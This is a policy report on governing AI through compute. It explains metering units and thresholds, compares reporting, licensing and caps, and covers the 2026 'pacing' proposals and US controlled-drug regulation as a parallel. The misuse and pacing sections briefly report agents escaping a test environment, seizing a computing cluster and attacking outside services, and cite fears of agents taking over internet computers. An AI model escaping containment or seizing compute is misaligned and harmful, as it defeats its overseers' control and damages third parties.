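# Licensing and metering AI compute: how it would work, what drug and utility regulation teach, and the main objections

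## What AI compute is, and what it means to meter or license it

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed that governments measure how much compute the largest AI developers use, or require them to get permission before using a large amount. Some of these proposals resemble the way governments license makers of narcotic drugs, and others resemble the way utilities meter electricity. A few rules based on compute are already law. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California statute both place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train.

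Proposals to license or meter AI compute concern industrial quantities, and most would not cover phones, games consoles or home computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for regulating compute, but advises governments not to regulate small-scale AI computing or any non-AI computing.

### Operations, chip-hours and utilisation

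The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a large model takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. The EU's threshold, for example, is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which measures speed. A training run has a FLOP total, while a chip has a FLOP/s rating. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used both measures, setting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of networked chips.

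The specialised chips used for AI cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Its prominent examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in "H100-equivalents", named after Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip.

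Companies that rent out compute usually charge by the chip-hour rather than by the number of operations. A chip-hour is one chip in use, or available for use, for one hour. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures contracts on chip rental prices (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*). Each contract covers 730 hours, about a month, and the conversion unit is one H100 chip running 16-bit arithmetic for one hour. The 16-bit specification matters because a chip performs more operations per second when the numbers are shorter.

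Chip-hours say how long the chips were busy, and FLOP says how much work they did. Utilisation connects the two. It is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a job achieves in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard formula:

compute (FLOP) = peak speed of one chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a developer runs 5,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to the H100's rating. At 40% utilisation the job uses roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, while at 25% it uses 9.7 × 10^24, just below it. Both cases involve the same 10.8 million chip-hours and the same rental bill. Calculating total FLOP from an invoice therefore requires a trustworthy figure for utilisation.

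Chips fall short of their rated speed because they wait for data from one another, slow down when they overheat, break, or share their time among several users. Li and colleagues tried to measure the shortfall at a Shanghai site with ten servers containing chips from several makers. Values projected from the makers' datasheets differed from the calibrated ones by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Li and colleagues work for a company that is developing its own metering unit, and they say nobody can reproduce the calibrated values from datasheets. But there is little doubt about the direction of the problem. The number of chips multiplied by their advertised speed gives a ceiling on the work done, and the actual figure can be well below it.

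### Training and inference

Training produces a model. The system processes very large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Developers then refine it with smaller rounds of training. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model answers so many people that inference also uses a lot of compute in total.

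The share of AI compute used for inference depends on whose compute is counted. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference, citing Amazon's estimate of 90% for its cloud business and Google's of 60% for its machine-learning work. The share appears to be lower at frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference for its products and research and development, and that research took a higher share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models, so a rule that counted only final runs would have missed most of the compute the company used.

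The two-way split also hides internal inference, which has grown in importance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides a developer's compute into seven uses: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and deployment to outside customers. Internal inference includes running the AI agents that write code and do research for the company. This is technically inference, but its purpose is to build the next model. According to the paper, frontier companies probably already track their compute closely because it costs them so much, and the hard part is likely to be deciding which category a given use belongs to.

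### Who makes the chips and who holds them

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading chips. In 2025 they took more than 90% of the world's supply, by value, of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, according to Epoch AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

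Finished chips go into data centres. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Most of these companies are also compute providers, which rent computing power to others. AI developers are at the end of the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. This difference matters to a regulator because a provider that rents chips to a developer has independent records of how many the developer had and for how long, whereas a developer that owns its chips has the only records.

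OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts the later figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

### Why regulators look at compute

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern because outsiders can detect it, its holder can deny others access to it, people can count it, and few firms supply it. They rated each ingredient and the resulting trained model as follows.

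| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability (access can be denied) | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements and not measurements, and the evidence behind them is stronger for some properties than for others.

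Detection works well for the largest sites. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it needs a building, a power connection and permits. By July 2026 Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction, and Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that they account for roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Sales records account for more chips than satellites do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in one count to the company that owned them, which still leaves between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips with no known owner. Finding a data centre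 also does not reveal what its chips are computing, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

Denying access to compute is possible because a chip is a physical object with limited capacity. While one user occupies it, another cannot, and whoever holds it can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. Access to an algorithm can't be denied this way once it has been published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Trained models are also hard to control, since thieves can copy the weights and run the model on far fewer chips than its training required. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that control over compute is most useful while a model is still in development.

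According to the paper, people can "easily" measure, report and verify computing power. That is fair for hardware, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, but it is less true of what developers do with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them relied on compute figures from the developers themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking whether a figure was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

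Concentration of supply makes the other three properties more useful, because a rule that binds a handful of manufacturers and compute providers covers most of the world's AI chips. Supply is concentrated today, but new factories or suppliers could change that. The four properties also don't establish whether compute is a good guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Reporting, metering, licensing and capping

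Four instruments recur in laws and proposals, though public debate often treats them as one. They differ in what the user of compute has to do and in whether an authority can refuse permission.

A reporting duty only requires a company to tell an authority about its compute. Executive Order 14110 is the clearest example. Companies had to notify the US government when they trained, or planned to train, a model above the order's threshold. They also had to share the results of safety tests and disclose the location and total computing power of their large clusters, but they did not need approval to go ahead.

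Metering means measuring compute use continuously or at set intervals, by a method that someone other than the user can check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes one version, in which a cloud company would apply the formula above to each job a customer runs, add up the results, and compare the total with the chip-hours on the customer's bills. Twice a year it would send the results, with supporting records, to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control office. The comparison with the bills distinguishes this from a plain report. Ansari rates such billing records as usable today, because providers already keep them for commercial reasons. Metering would rely mostly on these records for now, because tamper-resistant counters inside the chip that tally operations do not yet exist as working prototypes. He cites one estimate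 that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

Under a compute licence, a company needs permission to own, rent or use compute above a set amount. The regulator can refuse permission or attach conditions to it. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made a proposal of this kind in 2023, as did Brad Smith of Microsoft separately. Critics replied that licences would keep out new competitors and that the leading companies might come to influence the regulator. This objection applies less strongly to a duty only to report.

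A compute cap limits how much compute may go to a purpose, whoever the user is. For instance, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the California bill SB 27 would limit the share of a very large developer's compute that may go to frontier research and development, though the bill's text leaves the percentage open. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. A cap requires no application or permit, so a company that stays under the limit deals with the authority only to show that it has done so.

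A government could use the same number, such as 10^26 FLOP, as the point at which a developer must send a notice, ask permission or stop. It could also combine these instruments, as most detailed proposals do. Among eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include reports on compute use, four require an authority's approval before training, and two license developers or users. Two also include customer identity checks, which require compute providers to establish who their large customers are, much as banks must. Licences and caps both depend on measurement, because an authority must know how much compute a company used to tell whether the company exceeded its allowance.

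### From the proposals of 2023 to the bills of 2026

- 2023: Researchers and Microsoft's Brad Smith propose licences for large-scale AI compute. Other researchers propose customer identity checks for compute providers.
- October 2023: President Biden issues Executive Order 14110.
- February 2024: Sastry and colleagues publish their paper.
- 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act.
- 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 and convenes a working group on frontier models, as an analysis by the California State Assembly records.
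- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: The California working group publishes its final report.
- September 2025: Newsom approves SB 53, which the statute book carries as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil a federal bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create an agency for advanced AI, the subject of PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).
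- December 2026: State Senator Josh Becker unveils SB 27, as White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The federal Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

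## Deciding what the rules are for, and whether compute tracks it

A government might license or meter compute for at least three purposes: to find the models that need safety testing, to prevent people from misusing models that are already running, or to slow AI development. Each purpose requires counting different compute, and a scheme designed for one can be nearly useless for another. For example, a regulator that tracks only training runs above a threshold would not learn how many copies of a finished model a criminal group is running.

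### Which compute each purpose requires

Rules for finding the models that need testing should count training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Heim and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reasons: training a large model requires compute, developers can estimate the total before a run starts, and outsiders can check it afterwards. A regulator can therefore arrange tests before anyone has used the model. Testing matters because abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and later ones scored well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a rule of this type, modelled on US aviation regulation.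 According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing, and the government could block unsafe releases.

Misusing a running model consumes inference compute, and the person responsible often had no role in training it. Counting inference helps most with harms that need many copies of a model at once. A 2026 report on automated AI research by the think tank IFP describes how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A meter on that cluster might have shown activity that matched no declared job. It would help much less against one person asking one dangerous question, because a single answer takes very little compute. Inference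 totals also look the same whether the customer is running a cyberattack or a call centre, so preventing misuse probably depends more on customer identity checks and on filters that block harmful answers.

A government that wants to slow AI development has to count all of a company's research compute: training runs, experiments and internal inference. It also has to count inference for outside customers, because that compute is not building the next model. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group points out that a company could get around these limits by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its model, since the work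 would count as serving customers. Under the proposal, companies would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

### The 2026 arguments for slowing down

Slowing development was a fringe position among AI companies until the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That day 1,134 people had signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and IFP later counted more than 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

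The signatories argue that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and no tools exist for slowing down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and did not say whether the tools should involve compute.

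Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

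Amodei also addresses an old objection to pausing AI, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He accepts that the objection was good in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that even a year or two more to study them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

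In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises pacing as blocking the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have grown without matching gains in safety and security. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, exempting safety and security work, and postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the gap between the 14 days and the recommended 60 to pressure from investors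 and competitors.

Amodei defines both the speed limit and the pacing rule by what a model can do, so neither needs a compute threshold. Enforcing them would still require compute records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

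The evidence for slowing down is mixed. IFP found empirical support for the claim that automated research is getting close. The length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, predicts in a simple forecast that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is less clear whether automation has already sped up progress. Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, while METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. IFP considers the letter's other two claims, that automation is dangerous and that pacing is a good response, harder to measure. IFP also warns that slowing frontier AI development could delay benefits such as new cures. Its own version of pacing would set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of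 automated research. Once a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to customers, new applications and safety work.

Some critics distrust the AI executives proposing limits on AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows every company by the same amount would preserve that lead.

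Others think the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose audited disclosures of how companies use their compute, followed by a cap on the share that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. The AI Futures Project, where all three work, has modelled how much time the various measures might buy:

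| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pre-training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to rapid self-improvement |

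These are rough estimates from people who favour slowing down, and Lifland stresses that the ranges around the waiting-period figures are wide. But the differences between the rows make sense, because postponing one training run achieves little if the company keeps doing research on the same chips, while a cap affects all its research at once.

Supporters of pacing disagree about whether to limit compute. Some would instead require a safety case, in which a company convinces outside auditors before deployment that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. A compute cap avoids those judgements. It also applies equally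 to every large company, which makes it harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

The AI Futures Project admits that most of the extra time a fixed cap provides comes early, while models are still fairly weak, and that extra time is more valuable later. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), which Lifland co-wrote, rates caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and describes combining the two as ideal.

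### The objection that compute is a poor proxy

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), which outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than 20 times as many weights and about five times the training compute.

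Defenders of thresholds rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute rises. But regulators care about harm, which these laws do not describe. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that practical abilities do not rise as smoothly as errors fall. The harm an ability does also depends on the model's safeguards, who can use the model and what they want.

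The link has weakened further because capability has come to depend more on inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes how this happened. Many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model after GPT-4 to be much larger. In September 2024 the company instead released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and which did better on many tasks the longer it reasoned. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Training it almost certainly took fewer than the 10^26 operations that would have brought it under California's vetoed SB 1047. Other developers soon copied the method. As a result, what a model can do now depends partly on how much inference compute its user can afford, which a regulator cannot know when training ends.

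Training compute has also become harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate the data that trains another, restart a failed run from a saved checkpoint, or try a technique that turns out not to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of these operations should count. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, since counting all of its later use as training would push nearly every popular model over the threshold. A legislature could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to count their compute in ways that keep them just below the threshold.

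Finally, better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

time in years = 1 / log₁₀(g)

Research cited by Pistillo and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements were equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. If g is 3, the same tenfold drop would take 2.1 years. The nine-month figure predates the widespread use of AI agents in research, so the current rate may be higher. METR's finding about Anthropic concerned overall progress, not efficiency, but if AI assistance had also doubled the rate of efficiency gains, the drop would take 15 months. The falling price of using AI models does not belong in this formula,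 because it also reflects cheaper chips and competition among sellers.

### Filters, moving thresholds and rules for companies

Pistillo and colleagues concede much of the objection. They recommend using training compute as a first filter, not as a precise measure of risk. A model above the threshold gets closer testing, and the results decide what happens next. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on testing. If it misses a dangerous one, nobody tests the model, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that this can happen. Their reply therefore works better for reporting and testing duties than for a licence, because a false alarm sets a developer back much more when it has to wait for permission to train.

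A filter can still be useful as compute requirements fall, provided the largest models acquire dangerous abilities first. If testers found such an ability in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it would take about two and a half years, at the nine-month rate, before developers could reproduce it with a tenth of the compute. Governments could use that time to prepare defences, but the warning may be much shorter in practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out.

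Legislators can also let an agency update the threshold, which Pistillo and colleagues recommend and Hooker favours in some form. The right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. To keep catching models with a particular dangerous ability, the agency has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but to cover only the most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold because those models use more compute each year. Pistillo and colleagues put that growth at four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. If both trends continued for two years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^25 for the first purpose or rise to about 2 × 10^27 for the second, which is more than 100 times the first figure.

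Lowering the threshold covers more and smaller developers every year, while raising it exempts models as capable as the ones that first caused concern. Updating the threshold also requires an agency with technical expertise, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say the US government lacks. They expect training compute to become a worse proxy over time even if a competent agency revises the threshold regularly.

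Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. The rules would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a set amount. The US has perhaps five to ten companies developing frontier AI, so a regulator could identify them without calculating every model's FLOP total. The rules could also cover practices that aren't tied to a particular model, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for insider sabotage. They compare this approach with financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly and US regulators supervise the firms that sell them.

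This approach still uses a proxy, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object to proxies as such. Compute is one of AI companies' main expenses, so a spending threshold partly measures compute. The approach does not cover small developers. A company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would be exempt, as would someone running a stolen copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose relying only on company-based rules, and they leave specialised AI systems, such as those that process insurance claims, out of their argument. Some drafters combine spending and compute thresholds. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

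Company-wide rules are better suited to slowing development than to finding dangerous models. A cap on research compute restricts something companies need to make progress, so it works to some extent even if compute is a poor guide to the danger of any single model. The cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because researchers can do more with the same allowance. The AI Futures Project expects that some progress would continue even if companies had to spend all their compute on customers, because engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

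## How controlled drugs are licensed and counted, and what carries over to compute

The United States already licenses and counts controlled drugs, which can be useful but are dangerous when misused. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers opioid painkillers, stimulants, sedatives and drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs the scheme and has to keep these drugs available to patients and researchers while preventing diversion, the movement of legally made drugs to unauthorised users. The scheme has operated for more than 50 years and its failures are well documented, so it is a useful test of what licensing and counting can achieve.

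### What the Act requires

The Controlled Substances Act requires every business that handles a controlled drug to register with the DEA and record what it receives and passes on. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal guide for members of Congress, describes this closed distribution system.

The government first has to decide which drugs the rules cover. The Act sorts them into five schedules by medical usefulness and potential for abuse. Schedule I, which includes heroin and LSD, has the strictest rules. Schedule II includes oxycodone and amphetamine, which doctors can prescribe. The DEA can add a drug by regulation, and in an emergency it can place one in Schedule I for up to two years after 30 days' notice. Loosening controls tends to take much longer. In a 2019 court case, plaintiffs documented an average wait of about nine years for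 a decision on a petition to reclassify a drug. Chemists can design new compounds that no schedule lists, so the Act extends its controls to some "analogues" of listed drugs.

Manufacturers and distributors must register every year, separately for each principal place of business. Pharmacies, hospitals and doctors register for one to three years at a time, but patients do not register. The DEA grants a registration if it would serve the public interest, which depends largely on whether the applicant can prevent diversion and obey the law.

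The DEA also limits production of drugs in Schedules I and II. Each year it sets a national total for each drug, called the aggregate production quota, to cover medical, scientific and industrial needs as well as exports. Companies that make the raw drug receive individual manufacturing quotas, while those that turn it into tablets receive procurement quotas, which limit how much of it they can buy. For some opioids, the DEA must estimate how much people divert and reduce the quotas accordingly.

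A company can sell a Schedule I or II drug only after receiving a written order from the buyer, and the DEA gets a copy. Registrants keep records of what they make, receive and sell, and count their stock every two years. Manufacturers and distributors report their transactions to a DEA database called ARCOS. They must also run a system for detecting suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and report any they find to the DEA.

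The DEA aims to inspect every manufacturer of Schedule I and II drugs once a year. If a company refuses entry, inspectors usually need a warrant, but a judge can issue one without evidence of a crime, because there is a valid public interest in enforcing the Controlled Substances Act. The DEA can suspend or revoke a registration after notice and a hearing, or suspend it immediately if public health or safety is in imminent danger. Most record-keeping failures are civil violations, but knowing violations are crimes, and an opioid manufacturer or distributor can be fined up to $500,000 for each knowing violation. People who trade controlled drugs outside the system risk long prison sentences.

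### One batch from maker to pharmacy

A company that wants to make a batch of oxycodone tablets needs a registration and a procurement quota large enough to buy the raw oxycodone from another registered company. It keeps the tablets in a safe or vault that as few employees as possible can open.

A distributor orders part of the batch in writing. The manufacturer ships the tablets and reports the sale to ARCOS. The distributor reports the purchase, so the DEA can compare the two reports. The distributor then sells some of the tablets to a second distributor, and both companies report that transaction too.

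A pharmacy then orders tablets from the second distributor, which has to decide whether the order is suspicious. Courts have suggested warning signs, such as a pharmacy selling mostly controlled drugs or having many customers who pay in cash. If nothing seems wrong, the distributor ships the tablets and reports the sale. The pharmacy keeps its own records but does not report to ARCOS, so the DEA gets only the distributor's report of the sale. ARCOS also has no record of the final sale to a patient. State databases hold prescription histories, but some states restrict the DEA's access to them.

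In *Tracing Opioids Across the US*, Amico, Verginer and Schweitzer (2024) used ARCOS to reconstruct 375 million journeys like this one. Their data covered 499.5 million opioid shipments between 2006 and 2014, involving 610 manufacturers, 1,313 distributors and about 299,000 pharmacies, hospitals and other final recipients. Most packages passed through two distributors, and half of the oxycodone packages travelled at least 2,601 kilometres.

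ARCOS records separate shipments between pairs of companies, and the link to the original batch is lost when a distributor repacks its stock. The database therefore does not track the path of every pain pill sold in the country, although KFF Health News' *America was saturated with 76 billion pain pills for half a decade* describes it as doing so. To reconstruct routes, Amico and colleagues had to assume that distributors shipped their oldest stock first. When they assumed the opposite, the two sets of routes still overlapped by more than 98%, weighted by how often companies used each route. Such records can therefore show where large quantities went, but they could not reliably trace a single stolen bottle.

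### What the records showed about opioids

ARCOS recorded a rise in opioid shipments during the US addiction crisis, from 8.4 billion hydrocodone and oxycodone pills sent to pharmacies in 2006 to 12.6 billion in 2012, according to AP's *Federal data shows opioid shipments ballooned as crisis grew*. Over those seven years, companies shipped 76 billion pills, or roughly 35 a year for every person in the country. Three makers of generic drugs accounted for nearly 90% of sales, and six companies distributed 75% of the pills, according to KFF Health News. Prescription opioids contributed to more than 100,000 deaths during the same period.

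The DEA had authorised the production that supplied these shipments. It raised its national oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013 and made no large cut until 2017. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), the source of these figures, concluded that the DEA had responded slowly and made poor use of its data and powers.

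The suspicious-order system had almost completely broken down. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious orders, but the DEA's central database contained reports from only eight of them. The others had reported to the DEA's local offices, as the regulations told them to. When the watchdog asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them. ARCOS worked better but was slow. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so analysts often waited a year for complete figures. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which medical examiners detected in 949 overdose deaths in Florida.

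Registration was a weak filter because there were 1.7 million registrants. The DEA inspected new manufacturers and distributors, but rarely investigated doctors or pharmacists before registering them. It relied on applicants to disclose past misconduct. A doctor who lost a registration could apply for a new one the next day, and some succeeded.

The DEA also made less use of its strongest power, the immediate suspension. It issued 59 in the 2011 financial year and 6 in 2017. Two large operations against Florida clinics had raised the earlier figures, which explains part of the fall. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General also found that DEA investigators and lawyers worked badly together, and that the agency became more cautious after a judge criticised its evidence in a 2012 case against the distributor Cardinal Health. Congress made immediate suspensions harder to obtain in 2016, although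 most of the decline had already happened. The alternative was an ordinary revocation, which let the registrant keep trading until the case was decided. Even after an administrative judge had recommended a decision, the head of the DEA took nearly ten months on average to make it.

Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports that many drug companies defended themselves in court by arguing that their output was within the quotas the DEA had set. The distributors' trade association made a similar point in Chain Drug Review's *HDA's statement on Inspector General's DEA report*. This defence is partly reasonable, because a company that reports accurately and stays within its quota has done much of what the regulator asked. But the companies had other duties, and court exhibits in the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Washington Post Opioid Collection*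 describe distributors' strategies for evading the procedures meant to catch suspicious orders. A compute licence could create the same problem if developers treated an approved allowance as proof that their work was safe.

For years, outsiders could not examine the shipment data. Some companies said the records would reveal details of their business, and the DEA said the records were sensitive for law enforcement, according to WHYY's *Federal judge orders release of dataset showing drug industry's role*. A court released the 2006–2012 records in 2019, after two news organisations sued. By then, more than 2,000 state, local and tribal governments were suing the industry, and the data became central to their cases.

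This history shows that accurate measurement achieves little if the regulator receives the figures late or has no rule for when to act on them. It does not show that the country would have done better without a licensing scheme. Doctors were writing more prescriptions, many of them legitimate, and nobody knows how many deaths faster enforcement would have prevented. Tighter supply also had drawbacks. A presidential commission cited the hypothesis that scarcer and more expensive prescription opioids had contributed to the rise in heroin and illegal synthetic opioids.

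### Shortages and the burden on research

Quotas can also be too low. A US shortage of medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was entering its third year when the DEA raised the 2025 quota for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, from 21.2 million to 26.5 million grams. The increase did not take effect until October. The DEA denied that medical demand had exceeded the old limit and said manufacturers needed the increase to develop new products, according to Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time*.

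It is hard to say how much of the shortage the quotas caused. Another Filter article argued that the DEA's limits were essentially responsible. The DEA's presentation *Rise in Stimulant Prescribing* says that 80% of the Schedule II stimulants listed as being in shortage were available or in limited supply. This is weak reassurance, because "limited supply" could still mean that many patients went without. A company can also run out of its own share even when the national quota exceeds demand. The economist Marta Wosinska has proposed moving quotas to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, she argues that both the law and the regulator need to change.

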